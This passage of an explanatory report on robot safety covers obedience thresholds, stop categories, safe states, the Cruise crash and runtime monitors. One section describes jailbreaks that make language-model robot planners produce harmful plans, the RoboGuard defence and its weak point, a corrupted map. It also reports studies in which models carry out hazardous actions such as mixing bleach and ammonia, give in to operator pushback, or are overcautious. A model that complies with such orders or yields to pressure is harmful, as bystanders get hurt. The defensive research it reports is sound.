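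That result depends on the robot having the right model of what people care about. In simulations, when Milli and colleagues removed features that mattered to the person from the robot's model, the robot became less obedient than it should have been and sometimes did worse than one that simply obeyed. A care robot whose model covers distance and fall risk, but not embarrassment, might treat an urgent order to go to the bathroom as a pointless detour. Adding irrelevant features did much less damage, because it made the robot more obedient and the robot still did better than one that simply obeyed.

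They also propose a way for the robot to detect the problem. It obeys every order for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and counts how often it would have chosen the same action based on its own model and that order alone. If the model is sound and the robot uses the right method of estimation, its choice should nearly always match the order. If the two often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

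"Should Robots Be Obedient?" recommends that robots eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but err on the side of obedience for now. The analysis assumes that the person and the robot want the same outcome. The advice is therefore good when a carer gives a mistaken order, but it gives no reason to obey a relative who wants to hurt someone.

### Why "stop" needs fewer checks than an order to act

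The example uses the same error rate, e, for both kinds of mistake, but blocking the good action forfeits 10, while allowing the bad one loses 20. The difference is often larger in practice, because a robot that has stopped unnecessarily can usually start again.

Let q be the probability that a person who says "stop" is right that the robot needs to stop. Let c be the loss from stopping, whether or not it was necessary, and L the loss from ignoring a necessary "stop". The robot should stop if c is less than q × L, or equivalently if q is greater than c/L. If c is 1 and L is 20, the robot should stop if the speaker is likely to be right more than one time in 20.

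Obeying an order to act brings a gain G if the speaker is right, which has probability q, and a loss L if the speaker is wrong. The robot should act if q × G exceeds (1 − q) × L, so q must exceed L/(G + L). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 20, the speaker has to be right more than two times in three.

The care robot can therefore accept "stop" from almost anyone and check identity, role and judgement only for orders to act. It can stop for the visitor in the hallway, even though it knows nothing about them, because a stranger who shouts at a moving machine is surely right more than one time in 20, and a gentle stop that keeps supporting the person at the handle does little harm. In the logic of Briggs and Scheutz, the designer would add an obligation to stop when anyone tells the robot to, whatever their role.

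The argument fails when stopping is very harmful. If c is as large as L, the robot has no reason to stop even for a speaker who is always right, and a machine doing chest compressions comes close to this. Because a malicious speaker can wait for the worst moment, designers should calculate c for that moment in each task, not for an average one.

The argument for obeying every stop command also weakens when the same person keeps giving needless ones. Twenty such stops in an afternoon can do as much harm as the one accident they were meant to prevent, and each is evidence that the caller is unreliable. The robot might sensibly keep stopping but alert the carer, since the twenty-first call could be genuine.

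Some orders sound like "stop" but require the robot to act. "Let go" and "put it down" both end something, but they also release an object or a person, so the robot has to classify an order by its effect. In one task from a recent benchmark, the operator says "Put it down in front of you" to a robot that is holding a flammable aerosol over a hob it has just switched on. An order to start again after a stop is also an order to act, so it needs the full set of checks, including whether the speaker still holds a valid control lease (a time-limited right to command the robot).

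Few robots appear to set their thresholds according to the consequences of errors. *CATWAY* (2026) proposes a method for choosing whether to carry out an instruction, ask about it or reject it. It reviews three earlier robot systems with the same three options, and none of them ties its thresholds to those consequences.

### How language-model robots check orders

Many recent robots use a large language model to plan their actions. The model turns a spoken request into calls such as "go to region 1", and attackers can make it produce harmful plans with carefully worded prompts called jailbreaks. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, a guard placed between the planner and the robot's motors.

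RoboGuard first gives a separate language model the designer's safety rules, a description of what the robot can do, and a map of the places, objects and people the robot has found so far. The model reasons step by step about what each rule means in this setting and writes the result in linear temporal logic, a formal language that can express conditions such as "never enter region 3". A conventional algorithm then checks the robot's plan against those conditions. If the plan meets them, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces the plan with behaviour that meets them.

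The tests of the guard covered seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a bystander, with ten wordings of each in three kinds of simulated environment. The planner ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The strongest jailbreak produced unsafe behaviour in 92.3% of attempts without the guard and 2.3% with it. When attackers could adapt their prompts to the guard, they succeeded in 2.5% of attempts, rising to 3.8% if they could see the conditions the guard had generated and 5.2% if they could also see the map. On a real wheeled robot, the jailbreak worked every time without the guard and never with it. The robot still did all ten harmless tasks, although ten is too few to rule out occasional refusals of harmless commands.

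The algorithm provably enforces whatever conditions it receives, so failures occur when the language model omits a necessary condition. In some tests, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When the model didn't reason step by step, successful attacks in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

The guard's model never receives the user's words, so "I will catch you" would have no effect on it. An attacker would have to corrupt the map instead, and Ravichandran and colleagues accept that a badly wrong map would defeat the guard. RoboGuard also doesn't check who is speaking. It checks only whether an order is permissible, so some other part of the robot would have to assess the speaker's role and judgement.

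Evaluations from 2026 suggest that robots need a separate guard of this kind, because a model that refuses an unsafe request in conversation may still carry it out when controlling a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup. When asked for instructions in text, the models refused 73% of requests. When they controlled a simulated two-armed robot, they refused between 18% and 25%, depending on the interface. On a real robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials in which they directed the position of the grippers. One of the six, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused none of the requests on the real robot, although it had refused all of them in text.

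Missing information explains only part of this. When Sun and colleagues also gave the simulated robot's model a list of the objects in front of it, refusals stayed at 18%. On the real robot, Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 trials but still attempted the pour in 18 of those 21. Only 12 of 214 refusals came mid-task, and 11 of those 12 could have come sooner, because the clue was legible in the first camera image. The models seem to check for harm once, at the start, which is a good reason for a rule requiring repeated checks as the scene changes. The study has only five tasks with one wording each, so the percentages could easily shift with other tasks, but the drop in refusals is large and also appeared on the real robot.

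*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a benchmark, tested how models respond to harmless-sounding orders in dangerous scenes. Across six models, the share of episodes that ended in a hazardous action rose from 14% in chat to 47% when the model controlled a simulated arm. All of the measurable increase came from the three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, rose from 2% to 80%. The three closed models showed no clear change, and the two from OpenAI stayed at or below 10% in both settings.

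This is hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' finding that the seven closed models they tested, which were the only models in their study, all refused less once they had a robot. GPT-6 Astra was in both studies. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. Sun and colleagues counted refusals, so a model that attempted harm but failed still counted as not refusing, whereas Alt counted hazardous actions that the model carried out. Alt's robot also had ready-made skills, including one for speaking to the operator, which may have made objecting easier. Neither study establishes how safe the closed models are when they control a robot arm.

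Alt also tested whether models that refused a command could be talked into it, as the Nao was by the promise at the table edge. After a refusal, a scripted operator pushed back up to three times, first with reassurance ("the fridge is fine", about a Salmonella culture), then by claiming authority, and finally by pointing to the consequences of refusing. None of these replies added information about the hazard. Models gave in about twice as often when they controlled a robot as in chat. In 73% of all unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before acting, much as the Nao had.

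Safer models may also refuse too much. Alt found signs of overcaution in the safest models, which sometimes failed to complete matching tasks that had no hazard. Kuzmenko and Shvai found a similar trade-off in simulation. Training a robot with a penalty for safety violations made it more robust but overcautious, whereas blocking risky actions outright eliminated unsafe compliance with less damage to trust. Blocking works this well only if the robot can tell which actions are risky, which is hard with real objects.

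### Obedience, refusal and the replies to each

The best argument for obedience is that people usually know things that the robot doesn't. Simulations by Milli and colleagues show that a robot with an incomplete picture of someone's preferences can serve them worse by acting on its own judgment. Obedience also respects people's right to make decisions about their own lives. An elderly person may want to walk to the garden on a wet path and accept the risk, and a robot that refuses to come along takes that decision away from them. But this argument covers only risks that people take for themselves, so it doesn't give the relative the right to order the robot away while somebody else is leaning on it.

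Refusals also annoy people. *CATWAY* cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused. But it cites the study when discussing instructions that a robot cannot carry out, where a failed attempt often just wastes time, so the preference may not extend to attempts that could injure someone.

A robot may need to refuse commands given by mistake as well as those given in malice. Scientific American describes a distracted owner who tells a robot to pour the olive oil, not realising that it is still beside the hot stove, and a man late for a meeting who orders his self-driving car to speed up on black ice. Checking whether the speaker is entitled to give orders would stop a prankster who sends a care robot off for pizza while its user dozes on a park bench. It would not stop the owner or the driver, who are both entitled to give orders, so the robot must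 also check the consequences of a command.

One argument for obedience is that robots will sometimes refuse wrongly, and their refusals can sway people. Scientific American describes an experiment in which people told a Nao robot to knock down three towers of cans, one of which it had apparently just built. When the robot didn't protest, everyone had it knock down that tower too. When it protested, and eventually knelt and made sobbing noises, 12 of 23 people left the tower standing. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so the protest didn't come from any reasoning of its own. A mistaken protest could likewise talk a carer out of a correct order.

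People therefore need a way to overrule a refusal, but a spoken assurance is too weak for that, as the table edge and the Salmonella culture both showed. An override is safer if it depends on something the robot can measure. For example, a carer who wants the care robot to leave can support the person's weight, and the robot can go once the handle reads zero. A "stop" command should need no override, except in tasks where the designer has worked out beforehand that stopping could do more harm than carrying on.

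## What a safe state is for different robots

A robot can safely obey almost anyone's "stop" only if it has a harmless way of stopping. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the motors' power. These categories work well for a robot arm bolted to the floor but badly for a machine that needs power to stay upright.

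### Three ways to stop a motor

In a category 0 stop, the machine cuts power to its motors immediately. A manual from JVL, a motor manufacturer, classes this as an uncontrolled stop. According to *Stop categories*, from the motor drive manufacturer Lenze, the motor then either coasts to a stop or a mechanical brake halts it. In a category 1 stop, the motor slows along a planned ramp and loses power only at the end. A category 2 stop slows the motor in the same way but keeps the power on so the motor can hold its position. Lenze accepts categories 0 and 1 for emergencies but not category 2, presumably because a faulty controller could set a powered motor moving again.

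The category also affects where an arm goes as it stops. *Glossaries*, part of a robot arm's manual, explains that under category 0 each joint may brake as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. Under category 1 the arm stays on the path, which matters if engineers planned that path to avoid a person's head. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* recommends category 1 for machines with a lot of inertia, because an immediate halt could harm people or the machine.

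Modern drives often perform a category 0 stop with a function called safe torque off, which prevents the motor from producing torque but can leave the supply voltage connected. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* lists lower cost and faster response among its advantages. Safe torque off is meant to prevent an unexpected start and does not slow a motor that is already turning. An outside force can also keep the motor turning, so a raised arm without a brake would sink under its own weight. SEW-Eurodrive's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* pairs safe torque off with category 0 and the related function safe stop 1 with category 1.

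Emergency stops and protective stops differ mainly in what triggers them. A person presses an emergency stop when they see danger, whereas a safety device triggers a protective stop, for instance when someone opens the gate in a robot's fence. After a protective stop, the robot usually keeps its place in the program so it can resume later. According to *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from an industrial robot controller's manual, either stop can be category 0 or category 1, and installers can change the setting. People near the robot therefore can't tell from the name of a stop what the motors will do.

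None of the categories suits the care robot in the hallway as currently designed. With category 0, the wheels might keep rolling under the person's weight while the arm sagged and tipped the tea. Category 1 would bring the wheels to a gentle stop, but the arm would still lose power at the end. Category 2 would hold the cup level, but it isn't available for an emergency. One solution is to fit the wheels and the arm with brakes that clamp when they lose power. The robot would then keep supporting both the cup and the person after the power is cut, at least for as long as the person can stand.

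### The formal definition

The stop categories cover only the motors. To judge whether the result is safe, an engineer has to describe the surroundings as well, and control theory has a way of doing this. Let x be the state of the robot and everything near it that matters: positions, speeds, loads, whether anyone is leaning on the handle. Let K be the set of all states in which the risk is acceptable. A starting state x₀ is safe for a time T if

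there is an available control u such that x(t) ∈ K for every t from 0 to T.

The control u is whatever the robot does over that time, which may be nothing. It has to work despite every disturbance the designer has allowed for, such as a nudge or a wet floor. The robot also has to carry it out by itself, because a safe state must not depend on further action by a person. If T has no limit, control theorists call the set of safe states the viability kernel of K.

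A state can belong to K without being safe, because a robot can be harmless now and already certain to cause harm. Take a wheeled robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second, needs 0.1 seconds to react, and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It travels

1.5 × 0.1 + 1.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.15 + 0.5625 ≈ 0.71 metres

before it stops. If the robot is half a metre from a wall at that speed, it isn't touching anything, yet it will hit the wall at about 0.9 metres per second even with its brakes fully on. A monitor that waits for contact, or for a fixed gap of half a metre, will trigger too late. It has to compare the gap with the stopping distance at the robot's current speed.

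The 0.71-metre stopping distance applies to a dry floor and a stationary obstacle. If a wet floor halves the braking, the robot needs more than half a metre extra. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers another 1.28 metres in the 0.85 seconds it takes to stop, so the two should be about 2 metres apart when the robot detects the danger. If the robot is moving at 3 metres per second instead of 1.5, it needs 2.55 metres to stop, more than three times as far.

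Standing still doesn't guarantee safety either. A robot stopped on a railway crossing with a train coming is in a safe state only if it can still drive off in time. It can't do that if it has cut power to its wheels.

Under this definition, whether a state is safe depends on which controls are available. A fault can therefore make a safe state unsafe without moving the robot, by taking away the control that kept it safe. After a complete loss of power, the robot can do nothing to control its motion. A braked arm at rest stays within its limits, but a standing biped falls, so a stop button that cuts power can be right for the arm and dangerous for the biped.

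### Seven kinds of machine

The entries below are based on how each machine carries its weight and where people are likely to be. Individual products may have brakes or backup batteries that change the safe state.

| Robot | What loss of power does | Usual safe state | When that state is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced arm | The brakes clamp and the arm keeps its pose, but some grippers drop their load | At rest, power off, load held or set down | The arm has pinned somebody and keeps pressing |
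| Wheeled robot | It rolls on unless brakes engage | At rest on level ground with the brakes on | It is blocking a fire exit |
| Biped | Its legs give way and it falls | Sitting, kneeling or lying, then power off | Somebody is underneath as it goes down |
| Drone with rotors | It drops | On clear ground with the rotors stopped | The nearest ground is a road or a crowd |
| Walking aid or exoskeleton | A walking aid may roll away; an exoskeleton's joints go limp or lock | The user is seated, or has firm support until help comes | Locked joints hold up a wearer who has fainted |
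| Surgical robot | The brakes hold the arms, possibly with instruments inside the patient | Instruments still and not pulling on tissue, with staff able to remove them by hand | The patient moves, or bleeds where the arms block access |
| Driverless car | It keeps rolling unless reserve power works the brakes | Minimal risk condition: a stable stop, preferably out of traffic | Somebody is under the car |

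The drone's row leaves out hovering because a drone can hover only as long as its battery lasts. A drone with ten minutes of charge can hover safely for somewhat less than that, which gives it time to find a landing place.

The surgical robot's safe state also lasts only until the patient's condition changes, and the exoskeleton's only until the wearer tires, so a nurse or carer has to arrive before then. A manufacturer that claims a safe state for such a machine should say how long it lasts, because the time it takes for someone to come differs greatly between a hospital ward and a private flat.

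### Robots that fall when the power goes

A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly correcting its balance, which it can't do once its power is cut. Some humanoids now weigh almost 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), John Keilman reports in a mid-2026 article carried by Mint. He quotes Michele Silva of Reynolds & Moore, a safety engineering firm, warning that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". Makers told him they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid, which is hard to reconcile with the report that a five-year-old in Xiangyang lost four teeth.

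People near a biped have little time to react when it loses power. In a rough calculation that treats the robot as a stiff pole with its mass concentrated 0.9 metres above the ground, a one-degree lean when the power goes grows to 30 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. If the knees fold instead, the body could come down in about half a second. A bystander who notices immediately might step away from the slower fall, but a person leaning on the robot would fall with it. If a robot 1.8 metres tall with evenly spread weight topples stiffly, its head hits the floor at roughly 7 metres per second.

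Each stop category has a drawback for a biped. Category 0 makes it fall, and category 2 keeps it standing but can't be used for emergency stops. Category 1 is possible if the robot is designed to sit or kneel before the power goes off. But that might take a few seconds, and it requires working legs, sensors and balance software, any of which may be the reason for the stop.

The right choice also changes once the robot is on the ground. The humanoid that thrashed on its back at the Beijing conference in August could not fall, so cutting its power would probably have been the safest option. Ideally, a biped's emergency stop keeps power on long enough to lower the robot if it is standing, and cuts power at once if it is lying down. This adds a sensor that can fail. If the sensor wrongly registers a standing robot as lying down, the stop will cut its power and the robot could fall on someone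 next to it.

Neura Robotics, a German company, has tried to make the fall less dangerous. Its founder, David Reger, told Keilman that if the company's 176-pound (80-kilogram) humanoid, the 4NE1, detects a problem such as an unresponsive knee, it first tries to recover its balance. If it can't, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This mostly helps by reducing the area in which the robot could hit someone. A robot 1.8 metres tall that topples stiffly can hit anyone within about 1.8 metres, while one that folds up should land close to its own feet, though this wouldn't protect a child standing against its legs. The article gives no test results, and a collapse that needs working motors may not happen as planned when the battery fails.

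Other makers use wheels instead of legs. Dexmate puts long arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin says that the robot "will not fall". Keeping the weight low helps, but any wheeled robot tips if it brakes too hard. Suppose its centre of mass is 0.4 metres high and 0.3 metres behind the front wheels. It starts to tip forwards at a deceleration of 9.81 × 0.3 / 0.4, or about 7.4 metres per second squared. If raised arms and a heavy load lift the centre of mass to 0.9 metres, this limit falls to 3.3. The robot could still brake at 2, as in the earlier example, without tipping, but there isn't much room to shorten the stopping distance by braking harder.

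The more conventional answer is to put the robot in a cage. Agility, a company in Oregon, has its humanoids working behind Plexiglas at a car-parts factory, where a falling robot damages itself and perhaps some parts. Cages don't solve the problem for a humanoid intended for somebody's home.

Standards offer little help so far. BSI's project page for a new international standard lists the gaps: the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, the one for industrial robots leaves out the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that key standards lagged behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, including how robots cope with hardware failures and falls, so engineers have research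 to draw on even without a standard.

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is filling part of the gap with ISO 25785-1, on industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". It defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including bipeds, four-legged robots and wheeled balancing robots. The document was a working draft in June 2025 and is now a committee draft under review. Keilman says the panel expects to publish a standard by mid-2028. A second part will cover how to integrate such robots into particular applications.

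ISO 25785-1 would not have applied to the best-known humanoid incidents of 2026 even if it had been finished. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. The dancing robot in the Cupertino restaurant and the one that kicked a boy in Xinjiang were among members of the public. For such places, ISO points to other standards, such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots in general. Members of the public will therefore get less specific protection than workers, even though they know less about how a humanoid falls.

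### The Cruise crash

Driverless cars don't fall over when they stop, so their safe state can be a stop, if possible at the side of the road. The industry calls this a "minimal risk condition", but the risk need not be the lowest achievable. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that SAE J3016, which defines the term, describes only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and excludes safety from its scope.

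Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, decided how a car should stop by grading faults on a five-step scale, according to how much driving ability the car had left. A car with a harmless fault finished its shift, and one with a tolerable fault in a safety system finished its trip, under stricter limits if necessary. At the third step the car pulled over. At the fourth it used a backup system to slow gradually and avoid places such as junctions, and at the fifth it stopped quickly in its lane. This matches the formal definition well, because each fault removes some of the available controls and the planned stop changes accordingly. But the scale dealt with faults in the car, and the car had no significant faults just before the crash.

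The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the events in a technical analysis, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator together with a report by its lawyers. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody in it and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against her signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car. Counting from the moment the Cruise car touched her, events went as follows:

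- 0.78 seconds before: she lands in the car's lane, about 6.5 metres from the point of impact. A brake command at this moment would have avoided contact.
- 0.25 seconds before: the car starts to brake and steers slightly to the right.
- 0 seconds: the front bumper hits her at 30 km/h, and the left front wheel runs over her a quarter of a second later.
- 1.78 seconds: the car comes to a stop.
- 1.83 seconds: the car sets off again to pull over, with her underneath.
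- 3.8 seconds: a wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's motion.
- 5.8 seconds: a mismatch between wheel rotations puts the car into a degraded state, which makes it stop.
- 8.8 seconds: the car comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

The car stood still for a twentieth of a second. Without the wheel trouble, it might have continued for up to 30 metres, according to Koopman. So a check for mechanical problems ended the dragging. The software never recognised that a person was under the car, although her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout.

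After a collision, the software could either make an emergency stop and stay where it was or drive to a stopping place in the outermost lane. It chose partly by which side of the car had been hit, which it worked out from the last tracked position of the object. The pedestrian was so close that the laser sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software registered a side collision and chose the milder response, driving to a stopping place. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should still have stayed where it was. But the edge of the lane was labelled wrongly on the map, so the software rejected the spot and drove on.

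Exponent identifies the root cause as the software's misclassification of the collision as a side impact. Misidentifying the pedestrian made no difference, because the software treated everything it hit, other than vehicles and large objects, as a person. The car therefore drove off even though its software assumed it had just hit somebody. Koopman considers this a poor approach to safety regardless of how the software classified the angle of impact. He argues that after a collision a car should not move until it has established where every pedestrian and cyclist is, including any underneath it, and that it should briefly wait for remote staff. His diagnosis is more useful to other designers, because correcting the angle would have prevented this dragging, but a cyclist who really is hit from the side can also end up under the car's wheels.

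Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and one later recalled seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood". But the car was already pulling over. The assistants had the information and a working connection too late to change what the car did, so they had no human control in the sense that matters here.

The two analyses also differ over the first impact. Exponent doubts that a reasonable human driver could have avoided it, whereas Koopman stresses that the car could have stopped in time if it had reacted as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane. They agree about the pullover. Exponent concludes that an alert human driver "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". The 2016 BSI guide says that a robot should pose no more ethical risk than a human doing the same job, and by that standard the pullover was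 clearly unacceptable.

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit because, according to its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the pullover had increased the risk of further injury and Cruise had not disclosed it at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise's lawyers found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video, but that connection problems probably interfered and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company would pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over its report to the federal road safety agency.

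Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the updated version would have kept the car stationary, and estimates that the old one could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. The company's cars had driven a little over 5 million miles by then. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance is between 5% and 39%, so this single crash could have been bad luck, or the estimate could have been too low.

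### When staying put is the danger

A driverless car should not always freeze after trouble, because a stopped car can obstruct others. Cruise's cars had repeatedly blocked streets and got in the way of emergency crews in the months before the crash, and Koopman suspects that public criticism of this pushed the company's engineers towards moving cars out of traffic quickly.

Other companies have since run into the same problem. In December 2025, according to news reports, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the affected junctions and held up traffic. Stopping when the lights fail is cautious for a single car, but other drivers can hit a car standing in an unlit junction, and several stopped cars can block a fire engine during a power cut, when the city is more likely to need one.

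What happened in the last few seconds is a better guide to whether a car should stay or move than any fixed rule. A car that has just hit something should hold still, because somebody may be underneath and a short delay barely affects other traffic. Cruise's remote staff connected in under five seconds, so even a ten-second wait would have let a person see the scene before the car moved. A car that has hit nothing but can't interpret a dark traffic light has much less reason to wait, and should look for a place to stop outside the junction while it still can. It also can't count on prompt advice in a blackout, when many other cars may be requesting help at once.

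## Reaching the safe state while other tasks are running

A driverless car has one task to end when it stops, but the care robot in the hallway has three: driving, holding the tea and supporting the person. An exit routine is a prepared sequence that ends or suspends one task without causing harm. The robot has to choose a routine for every task it is running, make sure the routines don't interfere with each other, and finish before the designer's deadline.

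### The procedure

A stop command, or a monitor that detects a fault, starts these steps:

1. Freeze new commands. The robot accepts no new jobs and drops any in its queue, but its motors stay under control because the arm still has to hold the cup level.
2. Read the phase of each task. Sensors are a better guide than the task software's own record, which may list the cup as delivered while the gripper is still holding it.
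3. Choose an exit routine for each task according to its phase. An empty arm can simply stop, whereas an arm with a full cup has to put it down.
4. Resolve conflicts between routines that need the same limb, power supply or patch of floor. If the person slips while the robot's only arm is holding the tea, the arm should steady the person, even if the tea ends up on the floor.
5. Carry out the routines, at the same time where they don't conflict and in order of urgency where they do.
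6. Confirm the safe state by measurement. The wheel speed should be zero, the tray should register the weight of the cup, and the load on the handle should be steady.
7. Hold the state. The brakes stay on and the handle stays rigid until somebody with the right to restart the robot does so.

If a routine fails or overruns, the robot needs something simpler to fall back on, such as braking and sounding an alarm.

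*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar loop for robots that detect a problem mid-task. The software pauses pending controls and saves the robot's state and history. It may then stop the robot, change its posture or release its grip. Next, it observes the scene again, because moving an arm back to an earlier pose doesn't put the object back where it was. The loop allows at most two extra camera views of five seconds each, three physical retries, and 60 seconds in total. If the software reaches a limit or can't verify a required condition, it abandons the recovery.

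Sixty seconds may be fine for a gripper that has dropped a part, but it is a long time for somebody clinging to a handle. The loop is also meant to get the robot back to work, which is a different goal from making it safe. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes between removing the immediate hazard, restoring the conditions for the task, and resuming the task, and warns that achieving one doesn't guarantee the next. A stop command requires only removing the hazard. Until the care robot has reached its safe state, it shouldn't spend time working out how to get the tea to the armchair.

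### Stopping the care robot in three seconds

Suppose the wheels brake gently, at 0.5 metres per second squared, and stop in 1 second. The arm needs 3 seconds to set the tea down on a tray built into the robot. The handle's exit routine keeps it rigid for as long as anyone is leaning on it.

| Time after "stop" | Wheels | Arm | Handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Start to slow | Starts to lower the cup | Rigid |
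| 1 second | At rest after 0.25 metres, brakes on | Still lowering the cup | Rigid |
| 3 seconds | Brakes on | Cup on the tray, gripper open | Rigid until nobody is leaning |

These routines use different motors, so they can run in parallel and the whole stop takes 3 seconds. If the tea had to go on a hallway table, the whole stop would take 4 seconds, because the arm couldn't set the cup down until the wheels had stopped. Only the version with the tray meets a deadline of 3.5 seconds.

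*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends measuring recovery time until the system is back in its prescribed safe state. By that standard the care robot takes 3 seconds. A maker that advertised only the 1 second its wheels need would be leaving out the time the robot needs to handle the hot tea.

Gentle braking also keeps the tea in the mug. A deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared tilts the tea's surface by about 3 degrees. In a mug 8 centimetres wide, the tea rises about 2 millimetres at the front rim, or perhaps twice that if it sloshes. At 5 metres per second squared, the tilt is 27 degrees and the rise about 2 centimetres, so a full mug would spill.

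If the robot had no brakes that clamp without power, cutting all power at once could prevent all three tasks from ending safely. Rolling resistance alone might slow the robot at 0.2 metres per second squared, so it would roll 0.63 metres in 2.5 seconds, and further if the person's weight pushed it along. If the gripper opened, a cup 30 centimetres above someone's foot would land in a quarter of a second. If a motor keeps the handle rigid, the handle would give way under the person. Clamping brakes prevent most of this, provided the wheel brakes are weak enough not to throw the person forwards.

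Staying in the safe state is harder than reaching it, because the person may tire before help comes. A fold-down seat, like those on many ordinary wheeled walking frames, would let the person wait safely. The support task's exit routine could then end with an invitation to sit down.

### Combining exit routines

The right way to end a task depends on its phase. Suppose the base has three phases (standing, driving, and crossing a door sill), the arm has four (empty, reaching, carrying, and handing over), and the support task has two (somebody is leaning, or nobody is). The robot then has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 joint states, and a designer who prepares a separate stop for each has to write and test 24 stops. With one exit routine per phase, the designer needs only 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 routines, plus a check for conflicts between them.

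For a robot this small, the check adds back much of the work the designer saves. There are 26 pairs to examine: 12 of a base phase and an arm phase, 6 of a base phase and a support phase, and 8 of an arm phase and a support phase. The benefit grows with the number of tasks. Six tasks with four phases each have 4,096 joint states, but need only 24 routines and 240 pair checks. If each routine comes with a list of the motors, power and space it needs, software can dismiss most of those pairs automatically.

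Checking routines in pairs can miss conflicts that involve three of them. Suppose the battery can deliver 300 watts, and the exit routines for the wheels, arm and handle draw 100, 120 and 100 watts. Any two fit within the limit, but all three need 320 watts. The designer therefore has to add up shared quantities, such as power, across all the routines that could run at once.

The problem can be split by task only if each routine works whatever the other tasks are doing, or the designer states exactly what it relies on them to do. For example, the arm's routine might rely on the base never braking harder than 0.5 metres per second squared. The tasks must also affect each other only through the shared resources that the designer has listed. Every routine needs a time limit, and the end states must be compatible, so the arm must not come to rest where the person needs to sit down.

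These conditions fail when tasks are physically coupled. If a biped moves its arm to put down a box, its balance changes, so no exit routine for the arm is independent of the legs. The designer has to treat walking and carrying as one task and examine the combined states of both. The same could apply to a wheeled robot whose outstretched arm brings it close to tipping.

### Four designs for switching to a safe state

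The software that normally runs the robot may be the part that has failed, so something else has to start the exit routines. A runtime monitor checks whether the robot is about to break a limit and, if so, switches control to a simple, separately checked fallback controller. The designs below differ in how they arrange these parts.

| Design | Inputs | Switching rule | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
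| Simplex | The robot's state and the action that the main controller proposes | Switch if the action would take the robot to a state from which the fallback couldn't recover | The engineers assumed a different floor or load; both controllers rely on the same broken sensor |
| Fail-safe planning | A model of the robot's motion, predictions of how others will move, and the last checked plan | Carry out the emergency manoeuvre from the last plan if no new checked plan is ready | Somebody moves faster than predicted; very cautious predictions keep the robot from moving |
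| Backup control barrier function | The robot's state, a model of its motion, and a fixed backup policy | Change the main controller's command more and more as the safety margin shrinks | The backup policy is poor, or the model is wrong |
| PX4's drone failsafes | Battery level, radio links, position estimate and other health checks | Act when a check passes its threshold; if several do, take the most severe action | A check has no data and never triggers; the action doesn't suit the place |

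Lui Sha presented the Simplex design in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation explains that the design combines two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally wanted a safe way to test complex new controllers and to update controllers on running systems. The main controller can be as complicated as they like, because it needs no guarantee of safety. The fallback controller doesn't have to match its abilities. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the design as separating capability from authority, because the main controller may propose any action but affects the robot only while the monitor permits it.

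The monitor has to switch to the fallback slightly before the last safe moment. Suppose the care robot's fallback brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared and the monitor checks ten times a second. At 0.5 metres per second, the fallback needs 0.25 metres to stop. But the main controller might accelerate the robot at 0.5 metres per second squared until the next check. The robot would then travel 0.05 metres, reach 0.55 metres per second, and need another 0.30 metres to stop. So the monitor must switch when the rug is about 0.36 metres away.

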